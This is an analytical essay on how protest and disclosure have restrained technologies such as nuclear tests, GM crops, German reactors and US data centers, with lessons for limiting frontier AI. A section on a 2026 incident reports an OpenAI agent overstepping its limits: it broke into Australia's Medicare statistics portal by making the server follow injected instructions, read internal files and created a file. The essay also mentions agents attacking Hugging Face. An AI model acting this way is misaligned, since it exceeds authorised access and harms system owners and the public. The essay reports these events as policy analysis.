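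Reagan may have needed little persuading. Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and that grassroots activists and the two governments together shifted the talks from limiting weapons to reducing them. In a conversation with his secretary of state in the autumn of 1983, Reagan suggested proposing the elimination of all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". The remark fits either view. The condition he gave was about domestic politics, but few presidents would have responded to it by proposing abolition.

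Other historians also disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Henry Maar's history of the campaign, agrees with him that the movement significantly affected Reagan's policies. David Patterson, the other respondent at Wittner's talk, thought it was only one of several important factors. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of a book by William Knoblauch, praises him for claiming neither that protest forced Reagan into arms control nor that it achieved nothing.

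Gorbachev's rise to power best explains the timing of the treaty. The protests peaked in 1982 and 1983 and had mostly faded by the time the treaty came, two years after he took power in 1985. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the movement's ideas, and quotes him saying so in a 1988 interview. This is probably partly true, since Gorbachev often met peace campaigners, but he was also courting Western opinion at the time, which gave him a strong reason to say it. There is reasonably good evidence that protest made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but the case that it produced the treaty depends on its influence on Gorbachev, whom the protesters had no power to remove.

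### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to help the crops resist insects or weedkillers. The European Commission and several governments wanted a European biotechnology industry, and in 1996 and 1997 the European Union approved GM soybeans and maize. Environmental, consumer, farming and religious groups opposed them. Their demands ranged from labels on food to a complete ban.

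The approvals came at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government, after years of insisting that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Shipments of GM soya began to arrive later that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither BSE nor Dolly involved GM crops, but the campaigners now had a public that no longer trusted official assurances about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

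Retailers gave way before the European Union did. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, Britain's large supermarket chains promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products. Like the lunch counters of the American South, they could easily lose unhappy customers to competitors. They also had less to lose by conceding, because ordinary soya and maize were still available and the first GM crops offered shoppers almost no benefit. After that, farmers had little reason to plant a crop they might not be able to sell.

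National governments also had leverage. Austria banned an approved GM maize in 1997, the year in which 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block new approvals, announced that they would do so until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The European Union authorised no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. People call this a de facto moratorium because the EU never passed a law imposing it. Campaigners needed to win over only a few governments, not the whole European Union, and Green parties were in the ruling coalition in France and some other countries.

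The moratorium ended after the European Union adopted its labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. By then the crops had become very hard to sell. Harrison reports that European farmers grow only one GM crop and account for about 0.05% of the world's GM crop area. But the European Union still imports large quantities of GM soya to feed animals. The limit affected what farmers grow and foods labelled as GM, but not meat from animals raised on GM feed, which carries no such label.

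BSE is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. It would have made Europeans suspicious of new foods even if nobody had campaigned, but opposition rose most steeply in Greece, and Austria took some of the earliest action, when neither country had found a case of BSE in its own cattle. BSE also does not explain why people became suspicious of soya in particular, or why the supermarkets all moved within about a year. Some people suspect that governments were protecting European farmers and seed companies from American competition, which would have made the moratorium easier for them to accept, but the supermarkets had no such motive. Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence that protest changed the outcome.

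### Germany's exit from nuclear power

West German governments planned a large nuclear industry in the 1970s, and opponents wanted none. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the state government eventually abandoned the reactor. The Green party grew partly out of such protests and pushed the Social Democrats to oppose nuclear power too. When the two parties governed together between 1998 and 2005, they passed a law to close the reactors gradually.

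In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, despite a demonstration of about 100,000 people in Berlin. The extension was worth around €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies, according to Harrison. So at the beginning of 2011, after more than 35 years of protest, the government was still prepared to overrule opponents of nuclear power.

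On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The next day about 60,000 people formed a human chain to the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant in a protest planned before the accident. Merkel suspended the extension on 14 March and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. On 27 March her party nonetheless lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, and a Green became the state's premier. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

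Merkel said that the Fukushima accident had changed her mind about nuclear power because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. That may well be true, especially as she had trained as a physicist. But after the same accident, the French and British governments kept their reactors and continued to plan new ones. Unlike them, Germany had a mass movement ready to march the next day, a strong Green party, and a nuclear exit law that Merkel had overturned only months before. Decades of protest do much to explain why only some countries decided to give up nuclear power, although the accident explains the timing of Germany's decision.

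Germany is the only one of the four cases in which opponents ended the main programme. Merkel could give up nuclear power because Germany had other sources of electricity, including coal, gas and fast-growing wind and solar power. The energy companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

The policy also survived a severe strategic test when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut Germany's gas supplies. The government delayed closing the last three reactors, but only until 15 April 2023. That month a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought closing them was wrong. By then the limit no longer depended on public pressure, because it was law and the companies had spent years preparing to close the plants.

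### Harrison's estimates

For these cases and several others, Harrison estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Increase due to protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reagan's shift towards a freeze | 20–40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Europe's GM moratorium | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |

If the German exit had a 40% chance without protest, for instance, his estimate would give it a 50% to 70% chance with protest. He gives no figure for the test ban. The ranking seems about right. It puts GM crops highest and treats Reagan's change of tone as much easier to attribute to protest than the treaties are.

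The numbers are only informed guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases, though he studied GM crops in much more depth, and he warns that he may have overlooked important factors. He also discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. He originally defined the effect of protest as 100% minus the probability that the limit would have come about without protest. Jobst Heitzig, a commenter, pointed out that this treats an outcome as certain because it happened. If protest raises the probability from 40% to 60%, the true effect is 20 percentage points, but the original definition gives 60. Harrison agreed and changed the definition.

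He also looked for restrained technologies where protest might have had an influence, so his list cannot show how often protest fails. His estimates apply to a few promising cases and are not the odds that the next campaign will succeed.

Mikhail Samin, another commenter, objected that none of these movements had faced companies willing to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that politicians saw as uniquely important to national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. Harrison replied that lobbying on climate policy cost over £150 million a year, that energy companies in Germany had €73 billion at stake, and that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons vital before Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. He conceded that AI might be more strategically important than any of his examples.

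Harrison's own figures partly support Samin on money. In 2023 OpenAI was worth only about $30 billion, but the large technology companies investing in AI were together worth almost $5 trillion, compared with about $1 trillion for the biggest oil companies, so they could afford to lobby harder. The objection goes too far on strategic value, since few governments have ever considered anything more vital than nuclear weapons. But the United States limited its nuclear weapons only in agreement with the Soviet Union, and kept most of its arsenal. Among these precedents, governments acted alone only on GM crops and German reactors, where they had the least to fear from a rival.

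### Accidents, substitutes and what the limits spared

The four cases only partly support the common assumption among campaigners against AI that no one will listen to them until there is a disaster, or at least a frightening accident.

| Limit | Accident beforehand | Substitute | Main programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | *Lucky Dragon*, 1954 | Underground tests | Continued |
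| INF Treaty | None | Long-range and sea-based missiles | Continued |
| GM moratorium | None from GM crops | Ordinary crops | Imports continued, planting mostly stopped |
| German nuclear exit | Fukushima, 2011 | Coal, gas, wind and solar power | Ended |

Europe's moratorium on GM crops shows that protest can limit a technology without a direct accident, since no GM crop had made anyone visibly ill. It helped that BSE had just discredited the people who said the food was safe. Harrison also cites SCoPEx, a Harvard project to test equipment for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected to a test flight in northern Sweden, and the university's advisory committee put the flight on hold before the project had released any particles. However, Harvard lost only an experiment, and a university gives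 way more easily than a company with billions invested.

An accident isn't enough either. Nine years passed between the *Lucky Dragon* accident and the treaty, and Fukushima closed no reactors in France. An accident seems to make it suddenly harder for governments to refuse limits, for a short time, in places where an organised opposition can use it.

In all four cases, a substitute let the government or its suppliers do much of what they had wanted by other means. CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, fit this pattern too. Campaigners helped to win an American ban on some uses in the 1970s, but Harrison is less sure how much they contributed to the international agreements that followed. By then DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had realised that global rules would create a profitable market for its replacement chemicals. In Luders's terms, a substitute lowers the concession cost.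 These cases can't prove that protesters need a substitute, because all of them ended in some kind of limit. Nor does a substitute guarantee success, since France had other ways to make electricity and kept its reactors.

How far a government will limit a technology depends partly on which part of its aim the substitute preserves. Coal and wind gave Germany electricity without reactors, so the government could abandon nuclear power altogether. Underground testing let the United States improve its bombs without fallout, so it could satisfy much of the public while continuing the arms race. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI models. A limit on AI based on the test ban would restrict the models developers release to the public but let them train stronger ones in private.

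## How pressure works when development is concentrated and hidden

Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests crossed borders, and scientists could measure it in milk, so no government could hide such tests for long. Training an AI model in a data center leaves no such trace. The developer tests the model in private and may use it for months before releasing it, if it releases it at all. Until opponents know about the work, they can't press the company to stop it.

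### What opponents have to find out

To win a limit, opponents have to learn what a developer is doing, find out who is responsible, reach someone who can stop it, and then check that it has stopped. If they fail at any of these steps, the developer may still pursue its aim in full.

A company can start a training run without a public hearing, and the employees who know about it usually must keep it confidential. When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into a website, the owner may not notice, or may not know which company it came from. A few executives decide whether to train the next model. Most opponents can't remove them, and the governments that could overrule them often want the industry to grow.

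Checking that developers comply may be the hardest part. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that developers spread copies of a model across many chips during training and save many earlier versions. The best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model as promised therefore could not prove that no copies remained.

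Secrecy also changes the calculation for the invented company that faced a cost of $20 million if it refused its opponents and $15 million if it accepted a partial limit. That company assumed that its opponents knew what it was doing. If it puts their chance of finding out at one in four, refusing has an expected cost of only $5 million, so it carries on. With *p* for the probability that opponents discover the act and trace it to the company, the condition for accepting a limit becomes

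*C* < *p*(1 − *r*)*D*.

Even if a concession would end the opposition completely, the company concedes only if the chance of discovery, *p*, is above 75%. Secrecy can also increase opposition, because people are often angrier about something a company hid from them. If concealment doubled the disruption cost to $40 million, the company would concede once *p* passed 37.5%.

Outsiders' chances of discovery vary greatly with the kind of work.

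| Activity | What outsiders can see | What they mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | Land, permits, power lines, satellite images | Sometimes the client's name; what the chips are doing |
| Training | Whatever the company announces | When a run starts, how large it is, what it is for |
| Testing | Reports published with a release | Results before publication, and tests left out of the report |
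| Use | Released products | Models that only the company's own staff use |
| Incidents | Those that a victim notices or a company discloses | Those that nobody has noticed |

Data centers are the most visible part of frontier development, which helps explain why so many protests are about them. But outsiders can learn little about the models inside from looking at the building. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train and only a few to run. Reliable methods for telling from outside whether a data center is training models or running them are still at the prototype stage.

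### Wars that the public could not see or did not pay for

Governments have hidden wars too. American B-52s began bombing North Vietnamese bases in neutral Cambodia on 18 March 1969 and continued for 14 months. President Nixon told only a few sympathetic members of Congress. Officers filed reports that placed the targets in South Vietnam to keep the raids out of the military's ordinary records. North Vietnam knew about the bombing but could not easily complain, because it denied having troops in Cambodia.

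The *New York Times* reported the raids that May. The report drew little public reaction, and the administration wiretapped officials and journalists to find the source. Proof came only in July 1973, when Hal Knight, a former Air Force major, told a Senate committee that he had burned the real records and submitted false ones. By then Congress had voted to end all American bombing in Cambodia that August.

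Nixon had secretly bombed Cambodia for a year with almost no opposition, but he announced the ground invasion on television on 30 April 1970. Students went on strike at hundreds of colleges, and the Ohio National Guard killed four people at Kent State University. Within a week Nixon had promised to withdraw the troops by the end of June and to send them no more than about 20 miles into the country, and Congress later barred ground troops from Cambodia. Secrecy can't explain the whole difference in opposition, because the invasion also put far more American soldiers at risk than the bombing did.

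Governments can also weaken opposition to a public war by changing who bears its burdens. Researchers can test this with the Vietnam draft lottery of 1 December 1969, which assigned the risk of conscription by chance. Officials drew birth dates from a jar, and men whose dates came out early were drafted first. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men who had been preparing for college when they were surveyed as high school seniors in 1965. Those whose dates were drawn early turned more strongly against the war and were more likely to vote Democratic, and some of these differences lasted into the 1990s. The sample was small and left out most working-class men. A 2015 study by Tiffany Davenport found that parents were also more likely to vote in 1972 if their son's date had been drawn early.

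The United States ended the draft in 1973, and volunteers fought its later wars. Americans still turned against the Iraq war, but the absence of a draft may have made opponents less likely to act against it, since most families knew their children would not be forced to go.

Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument about money in *Taxing Wars* (2018). Americans paid for much of the Korean War through higher taxes, and Johnson added a 10% surcharge to income tax in 1968. The government borrowed to pay for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and cut taxes at the same time. Kreps argues that borrowing weakens democratic control because voters who don't see a bill have less reason to ask what the war is achieving. In survey experiments she ran with Gustavo Flores-Macías in the United States and Britain, people supported a war less when they read that a tax, rather than borrowing, would pay for it.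 Answers about an imaginary war are weaker evidence than behaviour in a real one, but they agree with the lottery studies.

Investors fund most of the growth of frontier AI, so the public rarely pays for it directly. Higher electricity prices near a data center are an exception. As with a war tax, people know what they are paying and roughly why. Campaigners against AI may find it easier to organise around such costs than around a training run, even if they think the training run is far more dangerous.

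### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to follow instructions sent through the public interface, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

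| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
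| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The public therefore did not know about the breach for 97 days. OpenAI recorded it after about 54 days and told the government 29 days later. The government told the public 14 days after that.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing its agents' past behaviour after some of them attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. The review led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations around the world. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds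 of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, but outsiders cannot repeat that search.

The Australian government had its own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September a minister's aide worried that OpenAI might announce the breach, and Services Australia's head of information security said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. A breach may embarrass its victim, so opponents cannot count on victims to disclose it.

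Once the public knew, OpenAI responded quickly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman declined to attend the hearing, but Kwon flew in and opened with an apology. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored training in real time, which had let it report another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

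On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says he promised mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, in a bill planned for 2027. The recommendation is weaker than his promise, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document creates no new duty. The government did not publish the review's findings.

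OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that reporting was voluntary and told the hearing that they would welcome a legal duty to report. They would lose little from such a duty, so it would be poor evidence that a developer can be made to give up something it values. Australians were already wary of AI, with 44% calling it a risk and 17% an opportunity in an August poll, and the breach involved Medicare, an institution they value. The harm itself did not produce the pressure. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

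### Peculiar, Missouri

Opponents in Peculiar, a small town near Kansas City, also lacked basic facts, but they won. *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, reports that a large technology company approached the town's leaders in 2023. Mayor Doug Stark announced the project in January 2024. The developer, Diode Ventures, planned a $1.5 billion campus with up to seven buildings on 504 acres, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The town added data centers to the uses it allowed on light industrial land.

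Residents knew where the campus would go but not which company would use it. Pi and colleagues report that Diode required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from sharing details with their constituents. The unnamed company at first met residents, sometimes in their homes. When the opposition did not soften, the company met only with the mayor and the town administrator, in closed meetings.

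Almost 1,000 people joined a Facebook group against the project. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar plan there, shared her campaign materials. In October 2024 the town's governing board of six aldermen voted unanimously to remove data centers from the zoning rules. One alderman, Robert Wells, said that staff had misled the board by comparing data centers to computer equipment manufacturing (Ledonne, *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*). The mayor blamed pressure from a "boisterous and ill-informed group".

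The residents could win without knowing the client's name because their objections to the size, the location and the loss of rural land applied to any client. They could attend the aldermen's meetings and vote against the aldermen at the next election. Afterwards, anyone driving past could check that the seven data centers weren't being built. People who oppose a training run usually have none of these advantages. The limit applied only locally, and Diode was developing several other campuses around Kansas City.

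Nondisclosure agreements about data centers are common. Reporters found at least 54 that elected officials in Louisiana had signed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that such agreements had hidden four of seven major projects in the state. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, found that some agreements bar officials from revealing even that the agreement exists. Developers say they need confidentiality to protect business secrets and negotiate freely. Confidentiality also shortens the time opponents have to organise before a vote.

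But such secrecy also gives people another reason to object. In Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* (2026), the political scientist Jacob Montgomery says that closed negotiations appear to be one cause of the opposition. In St. Charles, another Missouri city, residents tried in August 2025 to learn who was behind a proposed 440-acre data center, which turned out to be linked to Google. A year later, the city council voted unanimously to stop accepting applications for new data centers for a year.

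### Few companies, few factories and few experts

Concentration also helps opponents. Someone who wants to change how farmers use a pesticide has to influence thousands of farms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and people in the field know which ones. An agreement among those companies would cover most frontier development.

AI developers also depend on things that are hard to replace. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and machines from equally few suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. So few researchers can advance frontier AI that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

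Employees are in the best position to apply pressure, since they can see the work and the company needs them to do it. A group of senior engineers who refused to train a model could delay it by themselves, without waiting for the company to publish anything. Their leverage will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research. Barnett makes the related point that government restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do their work.

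Most other opponents can't control these scarce resources. Residents can vote out an alderman, but they can't stop a chip factory in Taiwan, and the governments that could restrict chips may want more of them. Data center sites are easier to replace than chips or experts. The United States has roughly 4,000 data centers, with about as many more planned, and Robin Saywitz, a political scientist at Saint Louis University, expects that some community will always agree to host one. If a few towns refuse a project, it will move elsewhere and perhaps be delayed. Stopping expansion would require many places to refuse at once.

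Concentration also gives some of the few companies under pressure more reason to resist, because a company that does little except train frontier models has no other major business to rely on. A diversified company such as Google could more easily give up one model.

### What disclosure laws would reveal

Laws can make developers disclose some of what they can now keep private. California and New York have passed laws specifically about frontier developers, while the Illinois protection described here comes from a general law on whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at work.

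| Place | What the law would bring out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California (since January 2026) | Public safety plans and a report with each new model; the most serious incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, which go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests |
| New York (from January 2027) | Similar public documents; serious incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
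| Illinois | Dangers to public health or safety that employees in any industry choose to report to the authorities | Anything no employee reports |
| European Union | Notice to the European Commission of models above a set amount of training computation; serious incidents; safety documents for regulators | Most of the detail given to regulators, and possibly models used only inside a company |

Unusually, the European notice can reveal a model before its release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. California's summaries of internal use are also valuable because they cover models that the public may never see.

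Even so, California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers catastrophic harm, and the theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in Australia, and the agent got round a government website's controls rather than OpenAI's. A law that covers only near-catastrophes will miss smaller incidents that show how well a company controls its models.

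All these duties also depend on developers noticing what their models do. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to find the Medicare breach. It might have shortened the delay after that, if the law had covered the incident.

Most of the information goes to officials. That helps if the officials want to act on it, but voters can't put pressure on anyone over a report they aren't allowed to read. The members of Congress whom Nixon told about Cambodia kept it to themselves. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which may reveal a pattern of incidents without naming the company responsible.

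Whistleblowers can supply some of the missing information. California protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate, but not if they tell a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. Employees who speak up still risk their careers, because a few companies do most of the industry's hiring.

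Barnett wants governments to go further and require companies to report what their models can do and how many chips they hold. He also suggests stationing permanent inspectors inside companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. Inspectors could check whether a developer was keeping a promise about training, which a published safety plan does not show.

### Whether dependence will weaken support for restraint

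Even if people know what developers are doing, they may come to rely too heavily on AI to want limits. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting frontier development, lists this among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining developers. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, he argues, people will see what they would immediately lose from a halt more clearly than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Some will owe a medical treatment to AI or depend on it for company. A government that wanted to restrain developers might then face popular opposition.

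Barnett expects company influence to make the problem worse. Companies can lobby and promise future benefits, and they will be more convincing as people come to depend more on their products. He thinks widespread dependence is hard to reverse, but that job losses or misuse of AI could turn people against the companies.

This is an argument about the future, and he does not test it. The American evidence so far points the other way. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, even though AI was already in wide use. But people can oppose a nearby data center and still want AI, so the poll doesn't show that they would give it up.

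In Luders's terms, dependence raises the concession cost, but a substitute can keep that cost down, as happened when Germany gave up nuclear power. Barnett's proposal would let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous and would stop only the training of more powerful ones. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work would lose nothing at first, but investors would lose money much sooner, because they are paying for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving.

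## What voters and local opposition have won from governments over AI

American governors have retreated on data centers unusually fast. Less than a year before August 2026, state leaders of both parties were competing for data centers with incentives and promises of infrastructure, according to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026). By July 2026, legislators in more than 30 states had filed over 300 bills about data centers, and local governments had adopted more than 100 moratoriums, according to the law firm Linklaters. Opponents have won much less over the AI models that run in data centers.

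### New York's pause

In February 2026 New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, said that the state would "continue to lead in attracting new technologies" but would make data centers pay for the electricity upgrades they needed (Hallum, 2026, *New York State Lawmakers Pass One-Year Data Center Construction Moratorium*). In May she said "we're not talking about a full-out moratorium here", according to a journalist interviewed in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Before the pressure peaked, she therefore wanted growth to continue, but on better terms.

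On 4 June New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Governor Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. On 14 July she instead imposed a pause by executive order, the first statewide one in the country. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists what the bill would do, and BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) compares the bill with the order.

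| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | Over 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more |
| Pause on permits | One year | Up to one year |
| Exemptions | Public research | Several, and wider |
| Electricity and water | Separate rates for data centers, 90% renewable energy by 2040 | Agencies study the effects and draft standards |
| Payments to others | Compulsory investment in host communities | Officials consider a grid fund that developers would pay into |
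| Labour | Prevailing wages, training, American-made components | Nothing |

The order was a compromise, since Hochul could have vetoed the bill and kept issuing permits. The timing suggests that pressure mattered. She ruled out a full moratorium in May, the legislature voted for one in June, and she imposed one 40 days later, less than four months before her re-election vote. High electricity bills are another possible cause, but they were already high in May. Bill Conrad, an assemblyman who had voted for the bill, thought her speed might be a good thing but also suspected that she was "doing this to appease people on this issue".

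Hochul's higher threshold probably mattered least. According to the bill's sponsor, the 28 large data centers waiting to connect to New York's grid would together draw 9,682 megawatts. They average about 346 megawatts each, far above either threshold. Sites between 20 and 50 megawatts matter to their neighbors, but much less to a company training frontier models. Opponents lost more when Hochul left out the bill's permanent rules. Her pause lasts a year at most, and she can cancel it herself, while the bill's electricity rates and community payments would outlast its moratorium.

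The order was also easier for Hochul to issue than it would have been for many other governors. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, points out that the biggest data centers had so far gone elsewhere, so she had few existing operators to offend. But Linklaters reports that requests to connect data centers to New York's grid had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May, with more than 8 of those arriving in 2025 alone. Such figures overstate what companies will build, because a developer can apply in several places for a single project. Even if only a quarter of the requests were serious, Hochul was still delaying about 3 gigawatts of new demand, along with the jobs and tax revenue it would bring.

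Governor Hochul continued to promote AI. EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a release from her office, praises Empire AI, the research programme she launched. It also says she wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reports that in September she also announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data center companies.

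Six months after the legislature passed its bill, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported on 2 December that the bill was still on its way to her desk and that supporters were rallying for it. She had until the end of the year to decide. In July, Conrad had expected her to ask for amendments and warned that such negotiations often last until December.

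By then voters had re-elected Hochul and could not vote her out for another four years. That November she vetoed another AI bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate answers, although it had passed almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta, among others, had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Four days later she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots. Her decision on the moratorium bill will be a better test of how much she is willing to give up than the July order was, because she is no longer campaigning.

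### Maine and Texas

Maine's legislature passed a similar moratorium earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center planned for a town that had struggled since its mill closed. In Luders's terms, the concession cost fell on one town whose residents knew what they would lose, and they were a much more sympathetic group than the developers waiting in New York's queue.

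Texas had far more planned data center capacity to lose than either state, with 22.8% of the US total according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, but Texas paused grid approvals for new data centers as the 2026 election approached. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said Abbott was "backpedaling" and called the change an election ploy.

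Under a pause of this kind, a company that can't connect to the grid can sometimes build its own gas plant instead. The pause didn't save Abbott either. He made a concession, but *r*, the share of the opposition that survives a concession in the invented company's calculation, stayed high. Voters who were angry about data centers could choose a candidate who had attacked data centers all along.

### The local ballot measures

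On 3 November 2026, dozens of American communities voted directly on data centers, and nearly all chose restrictions. The totals differ because counting continued for days and the organisations tracking the measures included different ones.

On 4 November, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported 41 ballot measures on data centers in ten states, with at least 33 decided against data centers so far. The next day, on National Public Radio, Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion*, reported more than 40 measures in ten states. On 6 November, Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reported for the election reference site Ballotpedia that voters had favoured limits in 40 of 41. The same day, the Associated Press story in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* cited the polling firm Redbud Consulting's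 count of 47 measures in 12 states, with restrictions winning in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete.

Both of the later totals include votes in which residents rejected something a developer wanted. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also includes nonbinding advisory questions in its total. Outright bans were a minority. Ballotpedia found five full bans and twelve partial ones. The one exception to the pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

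A success rate of 40 out of 41 is weak evidence of how the next town would vote, because data centers usually reach the ballot only where opponents have already organised. But the result is consistent with polls of people who live elsewhere. About three-quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new data center in their community, as did 75% of the public in an August survey by Heatmap, a news site about climate and energy.

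Ohio held more of these votes than any other state. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centers on particular plots. Voters in Piqua banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and the vice mayor, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. In Upper Sandusky, the proposed site of a nearly $1 billion project that included a gas plant, nearly 77% backed a ban. The project's developer said it would take time to evaluate the outcome.

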